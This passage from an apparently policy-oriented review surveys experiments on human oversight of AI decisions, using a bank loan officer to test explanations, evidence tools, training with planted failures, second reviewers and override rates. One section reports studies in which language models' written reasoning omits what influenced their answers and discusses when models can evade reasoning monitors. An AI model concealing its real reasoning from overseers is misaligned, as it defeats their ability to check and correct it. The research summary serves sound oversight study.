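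Correct advice didn't help significantly either. Clinicians would have scored 0.667 by following every recommendation, but those who saw the recommendations averaged 0.356, almost the same as without them. Many didn't follow the advice. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those who weren't familiar with it at all. Clinicians who were more familiar with it also tended to be less accurate and more confident, so a bank should be careful about treating an interest in AI as competence to oversee it.

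Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had raised accuracy in earlier studies mainly where the AI was much better than people, so participants could have gained by following it blindly. In one loan-default study they list, people with explanations closed about 68 per cent of the gap between unaided performance and the model's, but would have done better by always agreeing with the model. To give people a better chance of improving on the AI, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which their AI was about as accurate as an average participant. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

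On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. When people saw the AI's answer and its confidence score, they reached 89 per cent. When the most influential words were also highlighted, they reached 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when a human expert wrote them. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's top answer raised accuracy when that answer was right and lowered it when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

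The book reviews were an exception, because there the explanation improved accuracy by 5 per cent over the confidence score alone when the AI was wrong. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, which is feedback that few loan officers get. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes on book reviews were so obvious that participants, given this feedback, stopped trusting it.

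The results most favourable to explanations come from maze experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Half the participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong the path went through a wall. The drawn path led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones.

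Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by the effort involved: people can accept the suggestion, solve the maze themselves or check the path, and they tend to choose whatever seems worth the effort. A small maze is about as easy to solve as to check, so the path saves little effort, but in a large maze it saves a great deal. Two further experiments fit this account. When the path appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze, people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. When they earned 50 cents per maze instead of one cent, they accepted fewer wrong answers. In a small group of 15 people who saw the path turn blue where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. The blue line is hard to copy in a bank, though, because the software must already have located the error.

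### Can the reader check the answer?

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. For example, a reader can check an AI's solution to a maze by following the path it shows. Highlighted words in a beer review don't let the reader verify whether the review is positive overall, because it can praise the first sip and criticize the rest. Whether the reader can verify an answer depends more on the question than on the style of the explanation. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that says so, the reader can verify the answer, even though the highlighting looks the same as in the beer review.

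They sorted 29 earlier experimental tasks by whether the explanation let people check the AI's recommendation. In all five tasks where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. Of the 24 where it didn't, 21 showed no such gain, and in the other three people gained as much from the recommendation and a confidence score without the explanation. One of the 21 was a lending task in which Green and Chen used factor weights as the explanation.

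The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves after the results were published, and nobody measured how well participants could verify the AI's answers. The maze results also show that being able to check is not enough, because people could check the path in the medium mazes too, and it didn't measurably reduce their acceptance of wrong answers. Checking has to take much less effort than doing the task from scratch, as Vasconcelos and colleagues had argued.

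A loan officer can check the income on file and the bank's cut-off, but not the forecast of whether the borrower will repay. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications with identical recommendations, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading the officer by outcome would mark the same judgement right once and wrong once. They would instead ask whether, given what she knew, she relied on whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the system. By that standard, she should overrule the system when she finds sick pay in the income field, and should usually accept the forecast when the facts behind it are correct.

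Fact-checking experiments can compare evidence with explanations more directly. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people different kinds of AI help in judging whether statements were accurate. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. Another fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), cites an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources. The assistant that helped law students check court files for Los Angeles worked partly in this way, by taking them to the line in the file.

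### Evidence without a recommendation

If showing a recommendation sways people towards it, the software could leave it out. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two friends who give advice. One tells you what the right decision is and defends it. The other asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision software to resemble the second. The loan officer would open the van buyer's file without seeing "refuse". She would consider approving him and see the evidence for and against that, then do the same for refusing him. Miller argues that this suits how experts think, because they form a few likely options by intuition and test them one by one. A counterfactual tells her what would have changed the system's recommendation, but gives her no reason to think that approval is right as things stand.

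Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a tool on a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a piece of evidence x and a hypothesis h, it is

log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)],

which is positive if x is more common when h is true. Say that 30 per cent of borrowers who default have irregular incomes, compared with 15 per cent of those who repay. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm, 0.69, counts towards default. If 60 per cent of defaulters and 90 per cent of repayers pay their rent on time, the ratio is two thirds and the weight is −0.41. The software adds up the weights, which assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. The total of 0.28 raises a starting risk of 5 per cent to about 6.6 per cent. The officer sees each weight and can disregard one that she thinks irrelevant.

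Le and colleagues tested the tool by asking 302 members of the public to say whether each of 12 houses sold for a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about six of the houses.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the recommendation hidden | 54% | 41% |
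| Evidence for and against every price range, no recommendation | 53% | 24% |

When the recommendation was hidden, people departed from wrong predictions more often, but those who saw only one side of the evidence departed from right predictions nearly as often as from wrong ones. Those who saw evidence on all sides were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. If departures from wrong predictions are counted as hits and departures from right ones as false overrides, sensitivity was about 0.3 for people who saw the recommendation, 0.1 for those who saw only one side of the evidence, and 0.6 for those who saw all sides. These estimates are rough because they use group averages and two of the groups never saw the prediction they were "overruling". The group that saw evidence on all sides took no longer than the others.

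Even so, people who were shown evidence on all sides agreed with more than half of the wrong predictions. For one house that had sold for a high price, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and every participant in that group chose medium. Evidence from the model that made the prediction can contain the same mistake, so a tool of this kind would present the van buyer's sick pay as evidence of a low income.

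The error rate also matters. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and people treat it the way these participants treated the house-price model. With evidence on all sides, they would depart from about 23 wrong outputs and 232 right ones. With a recommendation, they would depart from 13 wrong outputs and 169 right ones, which does less damage. A bank with a good model might therefore lose accuracy by hiding the model's output, although people would probably behave differently with a better model.

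Unlike Le and colleagues, Benk and Miller found that participants took longer when they explored the evidence without a recommendation than when they got only a recommendation (48.5 seconds per word puzzle versus 28.9). A recommendation alone lowered the amount of evidence people required by 0.19 on the study's scale, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the extra time led to a steadier threshold for evidence but not to fewer errors.

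Many users like getting recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical decisions, more participants preferred information with recommendations to no AI support, and several said that a recommendation that differed from their first decision made them think again. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier than weighing evidence. Miller himself recommends his approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person has time to explore. It could therefore suit the officer who reviews complaints better than her colleague who has 60 files to clear before six.

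### Reasoning written by a language model

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so an officer who uses one may get a page of argument with each refusal. She can look for the faulty step if the page records how the model reached its answer. Otherwise, she may spend her time checking an argument that had little to do with the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per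 cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just a result of brevity.

Planted hints are artificial, but a similar problem appears without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked again with the two swapped. Some models gave the same yes or no both times, which can't be right, and wrote a plausible argument for each answer. This pattern appeared in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but in well under 1 per cent for the best reasoning models of the time. All these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about a system a bank would buy today.

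A model's written reasoning may reveal more on difficult tasks. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a model can easily leave an influence out of its text when it doesn't need the text to reach the answer. If the task is too hard to do without writing out the steps, the text has to contain much of the reasoning, and an influence becomes difficult to hide. A current model can probably refuse a loan on six facts without writing out the steps, but it might need to write them out to work through three years of a company's accounts.

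The officer can still use the displayed reasoning as a list of claims to check. If it includes the claim that the man earned 1,450 euros in March, she can check the March payslip, whether or not that claim influenced the decision. She shouldn't conclude anything from what the reasoning leaves out, because a page that never mentions nationality is weak evidence that nationality had no influence.

Written reasoning may also persuade people who would otherwise notice a mistake. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong and showed only its label, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the public about 76 per cent. When the AI gave written reasons, the two groups no longer differed significantly. That may be due to chance, but if it isn't, the reasons removed the advantage the tutors had from their experience.

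### A second AI as critic or opponent

A bank could have another AI look for faults in the first one's output. OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports that reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63 per cent of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring error. The model also found more bugs than the human reviewers did, but it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so here the humans helped mainly by rejecting false alarms. Programmers can check a reported bug by running the code. An officer could check "the March payslip is 400 euros lower than the others" nearly as quickly, but "this applicant seems unreliable" would give her nothing specific to check.

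In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers, and a person who knows less than either decides between them. The hope is that each side will expose the other's false claims. An early test, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), used human writers instead of AIs. People saw one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer about a long text they hadn't read in full. The arguments didn't improve readers' accuracy, although selected passages from the text did.

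Later experiments using debates with several rounds had better results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models argue about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had evidence they could trust, similar to the passages that helped in the experiment by Parrish and colleagues. Rahman and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AIs than after advice from one.

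These results are less relevant to a loan officer than the 88 per cent figure makes them seem. Khan's judges could not read the text, whereas she can read the file. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models as judges and found that debate beat answering without help when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but that the results were otherwise mixed. Each of Khan's stories also had a right answer, which one debater defended. If two AIs argue about whether the van buyer will repay, the file may contain no passage that settles it. And if both work from the wrong income figure, neither is likely to mention the sick pay.

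### Which transparency duties the results support

Gaube and colleagues write that explainability and information about uncertainty may be prerequisites for effective oversight. The experiments support a narrower claim, and the best case is for a duty to show the overseer the input data behind an output and the source of each figure, because people do better when they have something they can easily check. The AI Act requires providers to help the overseer interpret the output, but a provider could try to satisfy that requirement with factor weights and never show her input data such as a payslip.

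There is less evidence for the duty to disclose how accurate a system is and for whom, which would help overseers decide where to look. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave small groups 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as using the AI's known strengths and weaknesses to find undeserved points, and they asked to know more about what it could do. The workshops didn't test whether this information would help them catch more errors. The bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew their system's main weakness, yet followed that system as much as the fair one.

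Confidence scores are easy to provide and did as well as explanations in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. But every participant who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so the experiments can't show how much of the improvement came from the score.

A duty to list factor weights has little support as a safeguard for oversight. Such a duty may still be worthwhile for developers and auditors, since Fok and Weld think the weights can help these readers find faults in a model as a whole. Counterfactuals are harder to judge, because none of the 29 tasks in Fok and Weld's review used them. The counterfactuals that the Court of Justice suggested for refused customers could help the van buyer more than the officer, because the buyer knows what he earns.

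## Experiments on training and review procedures

Better information on the screen only helps an officer who knows how to use it and takes the time to read it. The bank can train her and change the steps she has to follow before a refusal goes out. Both measures should be judged by her hit rate and her false-override rate together, because a change that only makes her follow the AI more, or less, moves both rates in the same direction.

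*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested how people responded to advice that was right 75 per cent of the time, using different versions of an interface. With one version, people overruled 43.8 per cent of the wrong advice and 32.2 per cent of the right advice. With another, they overruled 35.4 and 22.6 per cent. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, was about 0.3 with the first version and 0.4 with the second, so the interface mainly changed how often they went along with the AI. Over the whole experiment, about two in three overrulings replaced advice that was right.

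### Teaching the subject and the system

An overseer can learn about the subject matter, how the system works, where it fails, and how to intervene. For the loan officer, this means recognising sick pay on a payslip, understanding what the score measures, knowing that the model handles couriers badly, and knowing how to get a refusal changed.

The evidence for training reviewers in the subject matter is encouraging but indirect. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists corrected far more wrong suggestions than the inexperienced ones and departed from right suggestions no more often. In *AI Knows Best?*, the tutors did significantly better than the public when both groups saw the AI's wrong labels, but not when neither saw any AI suggestion, so experience may have helped the tutors resist the labels. But these studies compare people who already differed in experience,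 so they don't show that a bank could produce the same difference with a course on payslips.

Courses on how AI works are usually called AI literacy courses. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* recommends teaching users what systems can and can't do, in plainer terms than developers use. For example, few people know how to interpret a model's score of 85 per cent on a standard benchmark, so the paper suggests giving them simple reports of how the model is likely to behave.

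People learn from such teaching, but what they learn may not help them catch errors. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people play the role of a language model in training. They then scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire than an untrained group (55.2 versus 51.4), with the largest gain in knowledge about data, but did not rate themselves significantly better at recognising when an AI was trying to persuade them. A questionnaire is a weak measure, since the clinicians in the antidepressant experiment who felt most familiar with machine learning tended to choose worse drugs.

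### Doctors who had taken an AI course

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a more direct test with doctors in Pakistan. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to look at ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the doctors got the recommendations as the model had written them. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

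In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed recommendations in three cases scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The whole gap probably came from those three cases, which would mean that the doctors scored about 28 points lower on them.

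So wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of teaching. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it, and untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. Another trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), also included only trained doctors, 60 in total. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that doctors may benefit more from AI support if they also get AI-literacy training. That is plausible, but testing it requires giving trained and untrained doctors the same tool.

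Medical students had similar trouble after a shorter lesson. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then asked them to rank possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups said the AI had influenced them more than students whose accuracy didn't change said it had. They noticed that the AI had changed their minds but apparently couldn't tell whether the change was for the better. This study had no group without the lecture either.

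### Letting trainees see the system fail

The best evidence for training comes from psychologists in Berlin, who let trainees experience an automated aid's failures. Participants ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm and named the fault. Participants could open readings such as tank levels and gas flows to check the diagnosis before ordering a repair.

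In a 24-person experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), some trainees were only told that an automated diagnostic aid might fail, while others saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The second group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but their oversight was still imperfect. About one in five participants in the whole experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012).

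Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested a different failure, in which the aid raised no alarm when something had broken. Everyone received a warning that the aid could fail, but only one group also experienced two missed alarms in training, with feedback from the experimenter. When the aid later missed a fault, 18.2 per cent of that group overlooked it, compared with 80 per cent of those who had received only the warning. At the next missed alarm the groups were nearly equal, at 18.2 and 22.2 per cent, so the warning-only group seems to have learned much the same lesson from one failure during the work.

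But what participants learned from one kind of failure didn't carry over to a different kind. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74 per cent of participants accepted it, and experience of missed alarms made no difference. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the system performs. If the bank trains the officer only on wrong refusals, she may still overlook the forged payslip in an application that the system approves. This narrow effect also has an advantage, because trainees who meet one kind of failure don't come to distrust everything the system does.

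The 2012 experiment was larger, with 88 engineering students. Half saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. For all students, the aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before giving a wrong one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure accepted this last wrong diagnosis (20.4 per cent), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (4.5 per cent). In the longer, two-hour session, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to check the correct diagnoses, and the others opened 92.0 per cent. The students who had seen an early failure slowly regained trust in the aid while it worked properly, but they kept checking its diagnoses.

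Manzey and colleagues did not measure how often students rejected a correct diagnosis. Closer checking probably caused few such mistakes, because the readings clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis. An officer can check an income figure in the same way, but seeing the system make mistakes early on might lead her to overrule more of its forecasts of default without helping her tell which ones are wrong.

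Checking can also fail when the overseer goes through every step. Of the 11 students who accepted the last wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the readings they needed, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. If a bank forces the officer to open every payslip, the officer may therefore open 60 a day without paying much more attention to them.

In experiments, teaching people about automation bias has worked less well than letting them experience the automation's failures. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught students about the bias before a simulated flight task. The students followed fewer wrong instructions from the automation, but overlooked just as many problems that it failed to report. When the researchers tried similar training on professional pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), they found no effect.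 Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in novices or experts. The later Berlin result shows that the right experience can make the bias much less common. It is still consistent with the review, because two students who had seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis anyway. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is closer to teaching them about the bias than to giving them experience of failures.

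Learning to intervene also seems to require practice. In an earlier experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues compared aids that did different amounts of the repair work. Students who carried out the repair steps themselves became better at controlling the system by hand. Those whose aid carried out the steps got better at diagnosing faults, but their manual control did not improve in the same way. Reversing a loan refusal is simpler than stabilising an oxygen tank, but the loan officer should still practise it, including the phone call to the employer, before she has to do it with a queue waiting.

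### Judging before the output appears

A procedure can require the officer to record "approve" or "refuse" before the system shows its answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which both clinicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. A language model's explanation had a particularly strong effect on physicians when it came first.

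Deferring less to an AI helps only when the AI is wrong. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. They also found the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording an answer first did not slow them down. The order may matter less in some tasks, since it made little difference to the doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

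Suppose the loan officer overrules 60 per cent of the AI's wrong outputs and 2 per cent of its right ones. She then starts judging each case before seeing the AI's output, and the rates rise to 70 and 4 per cent. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, she now corrects 35 of them instead of 30, but she also overrules 38 right ones instead of 19. Total errors rise from 39 to 53. The change is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about four times as much harm as a wrong overruling.

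Whatever these rates are, the bank can also use her recorded answers to find and audit the files where the system changed her mind. It couldn't identify these files from a log of only her final decisions. She can defeat the purpose by typing "refuse" in every box, but the bank would be able to see that in the record too.

### Delays and prompts

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested judging first and two other ways to make people think. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise. Others had to wait for the advice, and others saw it only if they asked. People accepted wrong advice less often under these designs than when the advice appeared immediately with an explanation.

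They also disliked the designs, and gave the worst ratings to those that did most to reduce acceptance of wrong advice. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. An employer can insist on a procedure its staff dislike, but they will have months to find ways around it. A delay of 30 seconds on each of 60 files would also take half an hour of the officer's day, most of it spent on refusals that were right.

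A prompt could instead direct a reviewer to the doubtful files. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi's team gave 72 doctors trained to use AI six cases with optional ChatGPT recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each recommendation, they saw a numerical rating and a traffic light, both based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

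This is a promising result, but the doctors received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The light gave doctors information about which answers were probably wrong, as well as reminding them to think. Because half the recommendations were wrong, even general distrust might have raised the average. The light also depends on other models detecting the error, so the van buyer's refusal could get a green light if they all used the same wrong income figure.

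### A second reviewer

Two people can check an output in parallel, without seeing each other's answers, or in sequence, where the second reviewer sees what the first decided. If the first reviewer agreed with the AI, the second has two reasons to agree as well. Even when people work side by side, they may add little to each other's checks. Skitka and colleagues found that crews of two were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction and to overlook a problem the automation didn't report. In a later experiment with pilots, automation bias persisted in crews.

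If two officers each caught 60 per cent of wrong outputs and their misses were independent, they would both miss the same 16 per cent of errors (0.4 × 0.4). Together they would catch the other 84 per cent, or 42 of 50 errors.

Now suppose that in 30 of those 50 files the error is easy to see, and each officer catches it 90 per cent of the time. In the other 20, the screen shows the system's answer and an income total but hides the sick pay behind it, and each officer catches the error only 15 per cent of the time. Each officer still catches 27 + 3 = 30 errors, or 60 per cent. But because they mostly miss the same files, together they catch only about 35, so the second officer adds about five corrections instead of the twelve the bank expected.

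The second officer also makes mistakes of her own. If either officer may overrule the system and each wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the right outputs, with only chance overlaps between them, the pair wrongly overrules about 38 right outputs instead of 19. If a missed error counts as five units of harm and a wrong overruling as one, one officer leaves 119 units. Two independent officers would leave 78, but two who see the same misleading screen leave 111, so the bank gets very little reduction in harm for the second salary.

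The bank could require both officers to agree before they overrule the system. This would nearly eliminate wrong overrulings, but officers working independently would then correct only 18 of the 50 errors. It would be better to make the second check different from the first, for example by giving the second officer the payslips without the system's answer or her colleague's. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches doesn't require the two checks to differ.

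### Planted errors with feedback

Airports use threat image projection to keep screeners looking for things they almost never find. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage, then reveals that the object was not real after the screener responds. The airport learns how many planted threats each screener catches, and the screener gets feedback that real luggage seldom provides.

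People miss more targets simply because targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated baggage for tools. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues traced this to a shift in people's threshold for reporting a target, while their sensitivity stayed the same. Several remedies failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold when targets became rare again.

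To test the loan officer, the bank could take an old application with a known correct answer, enter a month of sick pay as the income, and add the resulting refusal to her queue. The software would have to block any letter to the applicant. If she caught 60 per cent of the planted errors in 200 such files a year, the bank could estimate her detection rate to within about seven percentage points either way, which it could not do from an ordinary log. The bank would also have to audit some of her other overrulings, since planted errors may make her so ready to overrule that she reverses sound refusals.

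The bank can only plant the kinds of errors it has thought of. If every planted file contains sick pay, the officer will learn to find sick pay, but the missed-alarm experiment gives little reason to expect her to find anything else. Loans also differ from luggage. Everyone agrees whether a bag contains a gun, but the bank doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid, so it can plant a wrong income but not a wrong forecast.

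### Answering for accuracy or for the process

People check more carefully when they expect to justify themselves, but the effect depends on what they have to justify. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants in a simulated flight task accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants followed the automation's wrong instructions less often and noticed more of the problems it had missed.

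An employer can hold staff accountable for their results or for how they reach their decisions. *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than 1,000 people. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The latter shared knowledge more usefully. Holding people accountable for both produced better forecasts than accountability for reasoning alone, and more useful knowledge sharing than accountability for accuracy alone.

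The forecasters eventually found out what had happened, but a bank sees results only for the loans it makes. Holding the officer to account for defaults would therefore discourage her from overruling refusals. Asking her which document supports each decision treats approvals and refusals alike, but it may reward tidy explanations over careful checking. The Berlin students showed that people can open every reading they need and still get a critical detail wrong. Planted errors would let the bank measure accuracy on refusals too, so it could combine the two kinds of accountability more fairly.

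### How long training lasts, and what an update does to it

Participants in the Berlin experiments used the aid for only a few hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that in real workplaces such effects usually develop over months and years. Their students continued to check more closely through 20 correct diagnoses. A loan officer may see 1,000 correct refusals between lessons, and daily work with the system may meanwhile erode the skill she needs to check them. Canada's rule that some staff must repeat their courses therefore makes sense, but these experiments don't show whether they should do so every month or every three years.

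Training can become outdated when the AI is updated. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate version of an AI can make the person and the AI perform worse together if it errs in cases where the person has learned to trust it. It seems just as likely that a person will keep overruling the AI in cases where it has become more accurate. Suppose the bank has taught the officer to overrule refusals of couriers that fit a certain pattern, and 20 of every 40 such refusals are wrong. The provider then retrains the model on more couriers, and only 2 of every 40 are wrong. If nobody tells the officer and she goes on reversing all 40, she corrects 2 mistakes and makes 38 new ones.

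## Records of deployed systems: who overrules, and with what result

If the bank logged the officer's reversals, it would count 40 both before and after the update. The count wouldn't show that 20 were right before the update and only 2 after it. Organisations often judge oversight by such counts because their software produces them automatically. Finding out whether overruling the system improved the decisions takes much more work, and researchers have managed it for only a few deployed systems.

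### Reading an override rate

With the same symbols as in the accuracy formula, the override rate equals

pH + (1 − p)F.

A log records only the total, and many combinations of p, H and F produce the same total. Each reviewer in this table overrules 5 per cent of outputs.

| Wrong outputs (p) | Hit rate (H) | False-override rate (F) | Errors left in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 80% | 0.2% | about 14 |
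| 5% | 5% | 5% | 95 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.25% | 170 |

The reviewer in the top row is very good, and the one in the middle row may do no better than picking files at random. The reviewer in the bottom row is right in 40 of her 50 overrulings, but the system makes many errors and she lets most of them through.

The override rate limits the hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that staff overrule. If an audit finds that 20 per cent of a system's outputs are wrong and staff overrule 5 per cent of all outputs, their hit rate can't be above 25 per cent. A bank that audits a few hundred outputs can therefore use a low override rate to estimate the largest share of errors its staff could be catching.

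A high rate of agreement doesn't show how much influence the system has either, since people might have decided the same way without it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes a decision's consequences for the judge, who may, for example, expect less blame if a recommended release goes badly.

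### Outcomes that nobody sees

The bank can track repayment when the officer reverses a refusal, but not when she upholds one, because no loan is made. It could look at applicants with similar scores who did get loans, but officers may have approved them for reasons missing from the data, such as a reassuring call to an employer. These borrowers would probably repay more often than the refused applicants would have.

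Courts have the same problem with bail, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this by studying a city where judges work in rotation. Defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges more or less by chance, so the judges' cases are comparable.

Suppose that one judge releases 80 per cent of the defendants with low risk scores, and 14 per cent of those released get into trouble. A more lenient judge releases 90 per cent, and 16 per cent get into trouble. Extending a straight line through these two results to a judge who releases everyone gives 18 per cent. This estimates how an algorithm that released all these defendants would have done, including with those the judges detained. The method assumes that the line stays straight, which is safest when some judges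 release nearly everyone. Without the random assignment, this city's records would have shown only that somewhere between none and 98 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

A bank could do something similar by assigning files to its officers at random. It could also lend to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, and accept the losses. A child protection service can't ignore a random sample of serious reports to see what happens, so researchers have to rely on unplanned events that allow a similar comparison.

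### Child-neglect screeners with a faulty score

Since August 2016, staff who answer the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls when deciding whether to send a social worker to investigate. If the model's score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or higher, the software marks the investigation as mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the case. For a time, a fault made the software read some of the model's inputs as zero. Most of the scores staff saw were still close to correct, but some were far off.

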